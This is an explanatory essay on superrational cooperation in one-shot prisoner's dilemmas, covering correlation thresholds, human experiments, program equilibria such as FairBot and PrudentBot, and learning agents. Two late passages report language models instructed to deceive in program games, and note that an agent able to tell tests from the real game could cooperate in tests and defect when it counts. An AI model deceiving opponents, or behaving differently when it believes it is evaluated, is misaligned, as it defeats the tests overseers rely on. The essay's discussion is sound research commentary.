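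Two causal decision theorists can meet all these requirements and still defect. To cooperate on superrational grounds, a player has to believe the players' choices are connected and accept that such a connection should affect its own choice.

It is less clear whether it matters how the players formed their beliefs. Suppose two players reason very differently, from different evidence, but both come to believe that they share the same beliefs and decision rule. One view is that they should both cooperate, since agents can only act on what they believe. The opposing view is that the belief may be false. Alice might wrongly believe that she is entangled with a program that always cooperates, and so cooperate and get 3 when she could have got 5 by defecting. Both views can be correct, because the first is about what Alice should do given her beliefs and the second is about how much they lower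 her payoff.

*A Case for Cooperation* is more optimistic. It argues that siblings share genes, upbringing and values, and even strangers in a prisoner's dilemma face identical payoffs, so it would be surprising if their choices were completely independent. That is plausible, but cooperating is the better choice only if the correlation exceeds the threshold. In the essay's example, both prisoners serve one year if neither confesses and two years if both do. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. The threshold for these sentences is 1/2. If a woman thinks her brother is 60 per cent likely to stay silent when she does and 40 per cent likely when she confesses, the correlation is only 0.2, so she should confess.

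The essay also reports an economist's objection that the argument describes motivated reasoning. On this view, a player who wants the other to cooperate talks herself into believing that he will, and confuses forming a belief with making a decision. The essay replies that players who reason this way get better results. The evidential answer to the charge of circularity is stronger, because it relies on evidence the player has before she decides. The economist would be right about a player who adjusted her beliefs to suit the answer she wanted.

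### A game with lives at stake

Suppose two civilisations see each other once through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each sends one person to play a game. If you cooperate, you take on a 1 per cent risk of death. If you defect, you put a 2 per cent risk on the other player instead. You each face a 1 per cent risk if you both cooperate and a 2 per cent risk if you both defect, but defecting makes you safer whatever the other player does.

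There are at least three reasons why you might still cooperate:

- **Kindness.** You may care whether the other player lives. If you value their life at more than half of your own, sparing them a 2 per cent risk is worth taking on a 1 per cent risk yourself.
- **Correlation.** Your choice may be evidence about theirs because you both reason in similar ways. The payoffs here are (very nearly) additively decomposable, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so correlation is enough on its own if it is above 0.5.
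- **Reciprocity.** The other player may be nothing like you but understand you well. If they cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate, then your cooperating is evidence that they predicted it, and therefore evidence that they are cooperating too. You can measure this in the same way as correlation, counting only the part that runs through their prediction.

Kindness, correlation and reciprocity roughly add up, so you should cooperate if their sum is more than 0.5. Someone who values the other player's life at a fifth of their own could cooperate if the correlation were about 0.2 and the reciprocity about 0.15, although none of the three would be enough alone. The sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating, because a kind player should also mind the 1 per cent risk that the other player takes on by cooperating.

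Reciprocity resembles trade, where a shopkeeper hands over a toaster because you will pay for it, and you pay because he will hand it over. The two players in the wormhole game can't talk, so each has to predict what the other will do, and the less accurate the predictions, the weaker the incentive. Unless the players are extremely good at reasoning about each other, reciprocity alone probably won't be enough to make them cooperate. A causal decision theorist would give it no weight unless the other player predicts by running a simulation, since you might then be the person in the simulation.

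Correlation may be even harder to rely on, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. It probably isn't zero, since both players have been taken out of their ordinary lives and asked how generous to be to a stranger from another world, but it could be extremely small. Much of it may disappear as you learn more. If you have already watched many people like you play the game, you know roughly how such people choose, and you learn little more from your own choice. This is a serious problem for the threshold formula. Alice can use it if she knows the correlation is 0.4, but she may have no way to tell whether it is 0.4 or 0.004.

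A tiny correlation could still matter to someone who cares about strangers in general. Suppose a vast universe contains many games like this one, and your cooperating is evidence that a small extra share of all the players cooperate. Each of these extra cooperators takes on a 1 per cent risk and spares someone else a 2 per cent risk. If you care equally about everyone involved, this is worthwhile however small the extra share is. A tiny correlation gives you little reason to cooperate if you care only about your own survival.

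### Do higher stakes change the answer?

Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 makes every difference in the threshold formula 1,000 times larger, in both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold stays the same. A game with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0 requires the same correlation as one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the threshold either.

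The ratio between the risk you take by cooperating and the risk you spare the other player does matter. If defecting in the wormhole game put a 10 per cent risk on the other player, and cooperating still put a 1 per cent risk on you, the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/10. People may have this in mind when they say that there is more reason to cooperate when a lot is at stake, but the threshold falls because the other player's risk has grown relative to yours. If both risks were ten times larger, the case for cooperating would be about as strong as before.

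All of this assumes that the payoffs measure what the players want. If they are sums of money, the size of the stakes can matter, because people often care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose you have $10,000 and each doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you. When the payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and nothing, you value each dollar almost equally, so the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as *g* goes from 0 to 1, as before. When they are $50,000, $30,000, $10,000 and nothing, the threshold instead falls from 1/2 to about 0.37, because the first $10,000 is worth more to you than the last $20,000. Higher stakes therefore make you more reluctant to cooperate if you expect unconnected players to defect, and less reluctant if you expect them to cooperate.

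Higher stakes also make it more worthwhile to check who you are playing. Suppose, with the usual payoffs, that the other player has a 40 per cent chance of being entangled with you and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is worth 1.2 points on average and defecting is worth 1, so you cooperate. If you could find out which kind of player you faced, you would cooperate with an entangled player and defect against the other kind, for an average of 1.8. The information is therefore worth 0.6 points. If each point is a dollar, it would be foolish to pay $5 for it, but if each point is $10,000, you should be willing to pay up to $6,000.

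Checking is risky because you may learn something the other player doesn't know, and your reasoning may then no longer match theirs. An agent that has to act immediately can't check, however much is at stake.

### Do people cooperate more when cooperation pays better?

*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports an experiment with 348 people in classrooms at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each made a single choice for real money against an anonymous partner in the same room. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator got $1, and two defectors got $2 each. Two cooperators got $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session, and nothing else differed between sessions. After choosing, the players guessed how many people in their session had cooperated, and could earn $3 for an accurate guess.

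The table shows the results, together with the correlation that an evidential reasoner would need in each game.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Correlation needed (*g* = 0 to *g* = 1) | Share who cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 23% | 47% | 28% |
| $4 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 34% | 59% | 35% |
| $5 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 51% | 65% | 30% |
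| $6 | 0.20 | 60% | 68% | 43% |

More people cooperate as the threshold falls, as you would expect if some of them were reasoning evidentially. The guesses fit this idea too. Suppose a player would have the average cooperator's expectations if they cooperated and the average defector's if they defected. In the $4 game, they would expect $2.78 from cooperating and $3.74 from defecting. They would expect cooperating to pay slightly more than defecting in the $5 game, at $3.59 against $3.52, and about 25 cents more in the $6 game. The $5 and $6 games are also the two in which most people cooperated.

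This is suggestive, but the two columns of guesses come from different people, so they don't show what any one player would have expected after choosing differently. The players also guessed after choosing, so some may have picked a guess that justified their choice. The payoffs affected expectations even among people who had no choice to justify. Charness and colleagues asked 199 others to guess the results without playing, and their average guess rose from 46 per cent in the $3 game to 63 per cent in the $6 game.

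The players' choices followed their guesses closely. Of the 24 players who expected less than 10 per cent of people to cooperate, only one cooperated. All 12 who expected at least 90 per cent to cooperate did so themselves. A selfish causal reasoner would defect whatever they expected, so most of these people can't have been reasoning that way. But many people are willing to cooperate if they expect others to, and that would produce the same pattern without superrational reasoning.

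Several other motives could explain the rise from 23 to 60 per cent. Players might care about the other player's payoff, the total payoff, or repaying kindness. They might also bring habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people repeatedly. This last explanation has some support, because Charness and colleagues found that the ratio (R − P)/(T − S) predicted cooperation well in their own games and in repeated games from an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette.

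Players with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were more likely to cooperate, by about 3 percentage points for every 100 SAT points, even though they expected less cooperation from others. Perhaps a few of them had worked out Hofstadter's argument for themselves, but the effect is small and nobody asked the players for their reasons.

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation both makes cooperation more valuable and reduces the temptation to defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants, including one that varied the payoffs independently. That design can show which payoffs people respond to, but not why.

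### Large sums on television

Laboratory stakes are small, so some researchers have turned to game shows. At the end of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analyzes the choices of 574 contestants in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150.

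About 53 per cent of contestants split. The rate was 73 per cent for jackpots of up to £500, but fell to about 45 per cent for larger sums and stayed there even when the jackpot was more than a typical annual salary. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pounds looks like "peanuts" on a show where contestants could have been playing for tens of thousands, so people would rather look generous on television. Contestants in early episodes, who had seen little of the show, were also more likely to split a given jackpot if the largest possible jackpot had been higher.

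Results from other shows differ. List, and separately Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues, found that the stakes made practically no difference on the American show *Friend or Foe*, where they averaged about $3,500. Belot and colleagues found that cooperation rose with the stakes on a Dutch show. Overall, the game shows provide no good evidence that people generally stop cooperating when the sums are large.

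The *Golden Balls* results also give a rough estimate of the correlation between the two players' choices. Both split in 31 per cent of episodes, both stole in 25 per cent, and they chose differently in 44 per cent. Contestants who split therefore faced another splitter about 58 per cent of the time, while those who stole faced a splitter about 47 per cent of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.12. The threshold in this game, *g*/(1 + *g*), is about 0.35. An evidential reasoner who knew these figures would steal, expecting 47 per cent of the jackpot instead of 29 per cent. Even 0.12 is probably too high for a contestant to use, because the two players had the same jackpot in front of them and had just talked, so some of the correlation must come from things both could already see.

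The size of the jackpot cancels out of this threshold, so superrational reasoning alone doesn't explain why people split small jackpots more often than large ones. It suggests that they would split small ones less often. If contestants expected 73 per cent of unconnected opponents to split a small jackpot and 45 per cent to split a large one, they would need a correlation of 0.42 to justify splitting the small one and 0.31 to justify splitting the large one.

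*Golden Balls* isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, either. If the other player steals, you get nothing whatever you do, so a contestant who expects a theft can split without losing any money and look good to the audience. The contestants also talk before choosing, and many promise to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, but their opponents were no more likely to, and may have been slightly less likely. A superrational agent might respond this way to a believable promise, because the promise raises *g*, but so might an ordinary selfish player who has just learned that there is probably something to steal.

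### Do people cooperate more with those who resemble them?

The superrational argument depends on similarity between the players, so experiments on similarity come closer to testing it. In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, people briefly met a stranger before playing a one-shot game. From this meeting they formed an impression of how similar the stranger was to them, and this impression, together with the payoffs, helped explain their choices in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games.

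Koch, Dorrough and colleagues recruited 583 members of 30 groups in American society, such as Democrats, Muslims and the upper class. Each participant played a version of the dilemma that allowed partial cooperation, once with a member of every group. They knew nothing about the other player except one group that player belonged to. Participants expected more cooperation from groups they saw as similar to their own in social status or political beliefs, and they cooperated more with those groups.

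An evidential reasoner would do the same, but so would anyone who likes people similar to themselves and expects those people to like them back. An experiment to separate these two explanations would have to change how closely the players' reasoning matched without changing how they felt about each other.

In principle, the payoffs could help to tell these motives apart as well. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) model players who act as if their expectations of an opponent vary with their own choice, much as an evidential reasoner's do. In a *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016), they show that in prisoner's dilemmas this model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity, so some patterns of choice must fit one model and not another. Their model predicts that cooperation rises as mutual cooperation pays more, but ordinary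 kindness would produce the same rise, so that pattern can't tell the two apart.

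## What can agents with little time find out about each other?

A superrational agent needs to know how closely the other player's choice is connected to its own, and people have no good way to measure that. Computer programs could have an advantage, because one program can read another's code before it acts. Theorists study the extreme case, in which each player knows exactly how the other makes decisions. Real agents have less time and see much less, so it also matters how much cooperation remains when the players can't finish reading the code or have only a rough idea of who they are facing.

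### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. The players still play only once and get the usual payoffs. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described cooperative programs of this kind in the 1980s.

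Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest of these programs CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

A causal decision theorist can accept this argument because the other program reads yours, which means your choice of program affects the other player's move. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

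CliqueBot suits an agent with little time, since comparing two texts is almost instant, but it is very fragile. If one author adds a comment to the code, or writes the program in Python instead of C++, both programs defect. A population of CliqueBots could split into groups that defect against each other because of differences that don't affect how they play. An author could list other programs to cooperate with, but would have to work out beforehand which of them cooperate in return.

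### Simulating the other program

A more flexible program could run the other player's program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, yours runs mine, which runs yours, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the other player. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another one, but eventually a program in the chain cooperates without simulating. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

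The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector, who gets 1 + 4ε on average with the usual payoffs. If ε is 0.05, the defector gets 1.2, far less than the 3 that a cooperator gets. No program can get more than 3 against this one as long as ε is at most one third. If ε is higher, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally.

A smaller ε protects a program better against defectors but takes longer. On average, each program has to run (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, which is 19 if ε is 0.05 and 4 if it is 0.2. A program with time for only 20 simulations would fail to finish about one match in three at an ε of 0.05, but only about one in a hundred at 0.2. A program with little time therefore needs a higher ε, which makes it easier to exploit, and a defector gets 1.8 against it when ε is 0.2.

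This method makes a one-shot game behave like a repeated one. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between the two, in which 1 − ε takes the place of *p*, the probability that a repeated game continues. In a repeated game with the usual payoffs, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation only if *p* is at least two thirds. This matches the limit of one third on ε.

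Simulating the other players before choosing doesn't extend well to larger groups. In a three-player game, if each program cooperates blindly with probability ε and otherwise simulates both others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. The expected number of simulations is infinite unless ε is above one half, and a program that cooperates blindly more than half the time is easy to exploit.

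### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues avoid simulation by having their programs look for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

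Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. This isn't obvious, because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so you might expect neither to find one. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

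Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a FairBot, and let M be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. If M is provable, Alice's FairBot can prove that Bob's will cooperate, so it cooperates. Bob's does the same. So if M is provable, M is true, and anyone can establish this by reading the two programs.
2. Logicians have a method for constructing statements that refer to themselves. Use it to construct a statement L that means "if L is provable, then M is true".
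3. Suppose that L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, since one can check the proof. Putting this together with L gives a proof of M, so by step 1, M is true.
4. Step 3 shows that if L is provable, then M is true. But that is just what L means, so L now has a proof.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives a proof of M. Each FairBot can find this proof, and both cooperate.

Steps 2 to 5 are a proof of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove that "if M is provable, then M is true", it can also prove M. Neither FairBot has to make the first move or trust the other. The FairBots can have different code and even use somewhat different systems of axioms.

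The same reasoning doesn't lead them to defect, because a FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate and defects only when it can't find one. A program called CupodBot uses the reverse rule and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. If two CupodBots can search far enough, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect.

Critch uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment. If the first printed D instead of C, the other computer would be unaffected, so it seems the first FairBot could have got more by defecting. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A causal decision theorist can agree and still think that the printed move has no effect on the other computer.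 But she can't submit a program that takes advantage of this, because the opposing FairBot would read the program before choosing its move.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5. A superrational agent would defect here, since CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on anyone else's. To show that defecting needn't be callous, Barasz and colleagues describe a mock prisoner's dilemma between you and a cold virus. The virus cooperates by not mutating into something that would put you in hospital, and you cooperate by going out and infecting your friends. Few people would feel obliged to infect their friends because the virus hadn't mutated.

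The program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests.

The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
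|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an extra axiom for the second test.

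The second test also has to involve a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this general type looks only for proofs about how its opponent plays against it, and cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Such proofs can't distinguish the two, since both provably cooperate with it.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all the others. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally. They also deny that their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, because their programs exchange code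 with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

### A limit on the length of the proof

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so no real program could run FairBot as described. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, and defects if it doesn't find one showing that its opponent cooperates. Two of these FairBots defect against each other if *k* is too small for any proof, but Critch proves that they cooperate if *k* is large enough.

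He does this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose you can prove that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The theorem then lets you prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided that *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. For two FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*, because each cooperates if it finds a proof within its limit.

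How fast is fast enough depends on the proof system, which has to meet three main conditions:

- If you have a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, you can combine them into a proof of B by adding a fixed number of characters.
- You can turn a proof about all numbers into a proof about one number *k* by adding roughly log *k* characters. The system must therefore write numbers compactly, for instance in binary, and allow abbreviations.
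- If a statement has a short proof, the proof that this short proof exists can't be too much longer. Critch expects it to be longer only by a constant factor in a well-designed system.

Under these conditions, the proof that two FairBots cooperate consists of a fixed argument plus a few written copies of *k*. In binary, a million takes 20 digits, and doubling it adds one more. As *k* grows, the space the FairBots have for a proof grows much faster than the space they need, so it is enough once *k* passes some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the size of that threshold.

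The two programs don't need the same limit, as long as both limits are large enough. Critch also proves that two quite different programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will. These programs need higher limits for opponents with longer code, by an amount that grows slightly faster than the length of the code. Intuitively, a complicated opponent takes more effort to understand.

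Critch limits the length of the proof, but an agent with little time also has to find it. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number, so a program that checked every string would be far too slow. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove what moves such programs would make, because running them is impractical. A programmer might save a program time by giving it the proof of cooperation in advance, so that it only had to check that the proof applied to its opponent.

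A program's default move matters most when time is short. If FairBot runs out of time, it defects, so it scores 2 points less against another FairBot but never scores 0. If CupodBot runs out of time, it cooperates, even with DefectBot. Two CupodBots do better with very little time, because neither can prove that the other will defect and so both cooperate, whereas with more time both would defect.

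Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about the two programs into another proof of equal length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

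PrudentBot's second test is harder to carry out when proof length is limited, because it may require a proof that another agent's proof search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show why this can be a problem with a program they call AntiBot. When it plays itself, AntiBot looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so there is no such proof. AntiBot therefore defects, but this can't be proved in *k* characters or fewer.

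In general, proving that a search of length *k* fails may take more than *k* characters, and nobody knows how many more. A program may therefore be able to confirm that another will cooperate with it but not that the other would defect against DefectBot. It could allow longer proofs in the second test, but may not have time to search for them.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Few agents can read each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues model partial information by giving each program only the probability of facing each possible opponent. The program then cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify that opponent.

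Whether this supports cooperation depends on what information is missing. If you could replace your program with one that defects, without changing anything the other player sees, the other player would still cooperate, so you would gain by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, the only equilibria without randomising are those of the original game, so both defect. Even detailed knowledge of the other player, such as who wrote its program and how the program behaved in past tests, doesn't help if a program that defects, such as a mimic, would look the same.

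If an agent can distinguish tests from the real game, its author can make it cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game. An agent with little time would therefore do better to look for a few signs that a defector couldn't show than to collect many that it could.

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much information was enough, using eight programs that included FairBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They took some of the programs in their study from a 2013 tournament on the website LessWrong, where entries could see each other's source code. They varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removed, from none to all, and how cautious the programs were.

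Cooperation appeared suddenly as programs got more information about their opponents. When programs needed to be 80 per cent sure of facing a suitable opponent, they all defected if information about the opponent's behaviour removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48 per cent. When they needed to be only 50 per cent sure, the threshold fell to 14 per cent, or 7 per cent with information about similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had complete information.

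The same thresholds appeared when Duclaux and colleagues let programs with above-average payoffs spread through a population. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully above the threshold, and none did below it. With complete information, FairBot sometimes took over the population, but more often it coexisted with CooperateBot and a version of tit for tat.

The exact percentages depend on the eight programs and on payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so they probably won't hold in other cases. Time spent searching for proofs also didn't reduce the programs' payoffs. These results show that fairly vague information can be enough for cooperation, but not that obtaining it would be worth the effort.

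### Seeing only how similar you are

A player might know nothing about the other except how similar the two of them are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Each player submits a policy, which is a rule for choosing a move based on a single number. That number measures, possibly with some random error, how differently the two policies make the decision. The policies are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

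In the main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player picks a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

Suppose both players choose a threshold of 1. There is no gap between them, so neither ever sees a difference above 1, and both always cooperate. If you lower your threshold to 0.9, you cooperate only 80 per cent of the time, both because you have become stricter and because the gap between you and the other player has grown to 0.1. The other player sees the same gap but hasn't become stricter, so they cooperate 90 per cent of the time. You gain 0.2 by cooperating less but lose 0.3 because the other player also cooperates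 less, so your payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

If you lower your threshold, the other player's cooperation falls half as fast as yours, so you have no reason to lower it as long as receiving cooperation is worth at least twice what cooperating costs. This resembles the condition for superrational cooperation, which requires the correlation between decisions to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Here, however, the other player's policy responds directly to the similarity, so a causal decision theorist would choose the same threshold.

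With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this equilibrium disappears. Defecting against a cooperator now gains 2 points instead of 1, and lowering your threshold to 0.9 would raise your payoff from 3 to 3.08.

The distribution of the error also matters. If it is a bell curve, and a player gains exactly twice as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating, Oesterheld and colleagues show that in equilibrium both players choose the same threshold. This threshold is at or below the peak of the curve, so each player cooperates at most half the time. A bell curve has no lower limit, so even a very low threshold leaves some chance of cooperating. In the main example, the error is never below 0, so two players with thresholds below 0 always defect, even against an exact copy, and this is also an equilibrium.

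Agents that see only a single number measuring how different they are can cooperate as much as agents that know each other's complete code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be as simple as 0 for "similar" and 1 for "different", but it may have to be a strange one, for example if the equilibrium has one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time.

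More natural measures of the difference between policies give fairer results. Suppose that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy seems closer to yours than an exact copy, and that a large difference reveals little about the other player. In a symmetric game where each move has a fixed effect on each player's payoff, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. Superrationality reaches the same symmetry by assuming that the players think alike, whereas here it follows from their incentives.

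### Can learning systems find these equilibria?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on their similarity. They made cooperating and defecting complicated tasks, so a network had to learn how to do either. Two networks would get −1 each if both cooperated perfectly and −5 each if both defected perfectly. The networks took turns learning to do better against each other's current policy.

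Starting from random settings, the networks learned to defect, and their average payoff over 26 runs was about −5.3. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does so, and neither network was likely to discover this by chance.

The researchers then gave each network preliminary training against copies of itself, which rewards cooperation, and against randomly generated opponents, which rewards defection. After this, the networks learned to cooperate at least partly in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

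Practice against copies rewards whatever policy does best when the other player has it too, which is the policy a superrational player would choose. But the researchers built this practice into the training, and the networks lost some of their cooperation once they began to learn from each other. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation can partly survive selfish learning after a suitable start, but it doesn't show that selfish learners will discover cooperation on their own. Random opponents are also easier to tell apart from copies than a trained defector would be.

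Language models, AI systems that produce text and code, can read people's programs and write their own. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well these models understand other players' programs. They showed the models 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated.

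Some models had to answer immediately and then answered again after reasoning step by step. The difference between the two sets of answers gives a rough idea of what an agent loses by not having time to think.

| Model | Correct when answering immediately | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 85% |
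| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 86% |

The weakest models learned almost nothing from a quick look at the code, doing little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The strongest lost only a few percentage points of accuracy by answering immediately. Replacing every name in the code with meaningless text made little difference overall, so the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. But it is easier to predict how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates than one that is trying to predict it.

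In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to get the highest payoff they could, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the models could read the program their opponent had used in the last one. The programs could also read each other's code while playing.

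Many programs did this in the first stage, but they did it much less in later stages. The programs for the prisoner's dilemma also became simpler, often turning into versions of tit for tat. The models that avoided deception lost something to the others, but not much. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate selection, a population of non-deceptive models and a population of deceptive models were each stable.

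These programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each stage, so they could respond to a defection in the next round without knowing anything about their opponent's code. That is probably why they stopped reading it. A one-shot game has no next round, so the success of these models is only weak evidence that they would cooperate in one.

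## Does selection eliminate agents that cooperate in one-shot dilemmas?

The simplest models of selection don't include agents' reasoning. In one such model, some agents in a large population always cooperate and the rest always defect. They pair up at random and play one prisoner's dilemma, and each leaves one copy of itself per point scored. A superrational agent fits this model if it can't tell who it is facing and always thinks its decision is closely enough connected to the other player's to make cooperating worthwhile. It then always cooperates, so it has the same fitness as any other cooperator.

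### Random pairing

Let *x* be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x*, so it scores 3*x* on average. A defector averages 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Cooperators therefore score 1 + *x* less than defectors, a gap of about 1 point when cooperators are rare and nearly 2 when almost everyone cooperates.

To find out what happens over time, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from a simple rule. A type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If *F* is the cooperators' fitness and *A* is the average, and shares change only slightly in each generation, the rule becomes the replicator equation:

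d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*F* − *A*)/*A*

The average includes both types, so *F* − *A* equals the gap between cooperators and defectors multiplied by 1 − *x*. With the usual payoffs, this gives

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)/*A*

The right-hand side is negative whenever the population contains both types, so the share of cooperators falls from any mixed start. If 99 per cent of the population cooperates at first, that share drops below half after nine generations and below 1 per cent after 13. The average score falls from about 3 to about 1. Defectors spread because they outscore the cooperators of their own generation, even though the last defectors score much lower than the first cooperators did.

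Ethan Akin proved a general version of this result in 1980. If every strategy is present at the start, the replicator dynamics drive out any strictly dominated strategy in the limit. A population of only cooperators would stay that way, because the equation can't create a missing type, but a single defector would start their decline. The cooperators' share approaches zero without reaching it, though in a real, finite population the last cooperator eventually dies.

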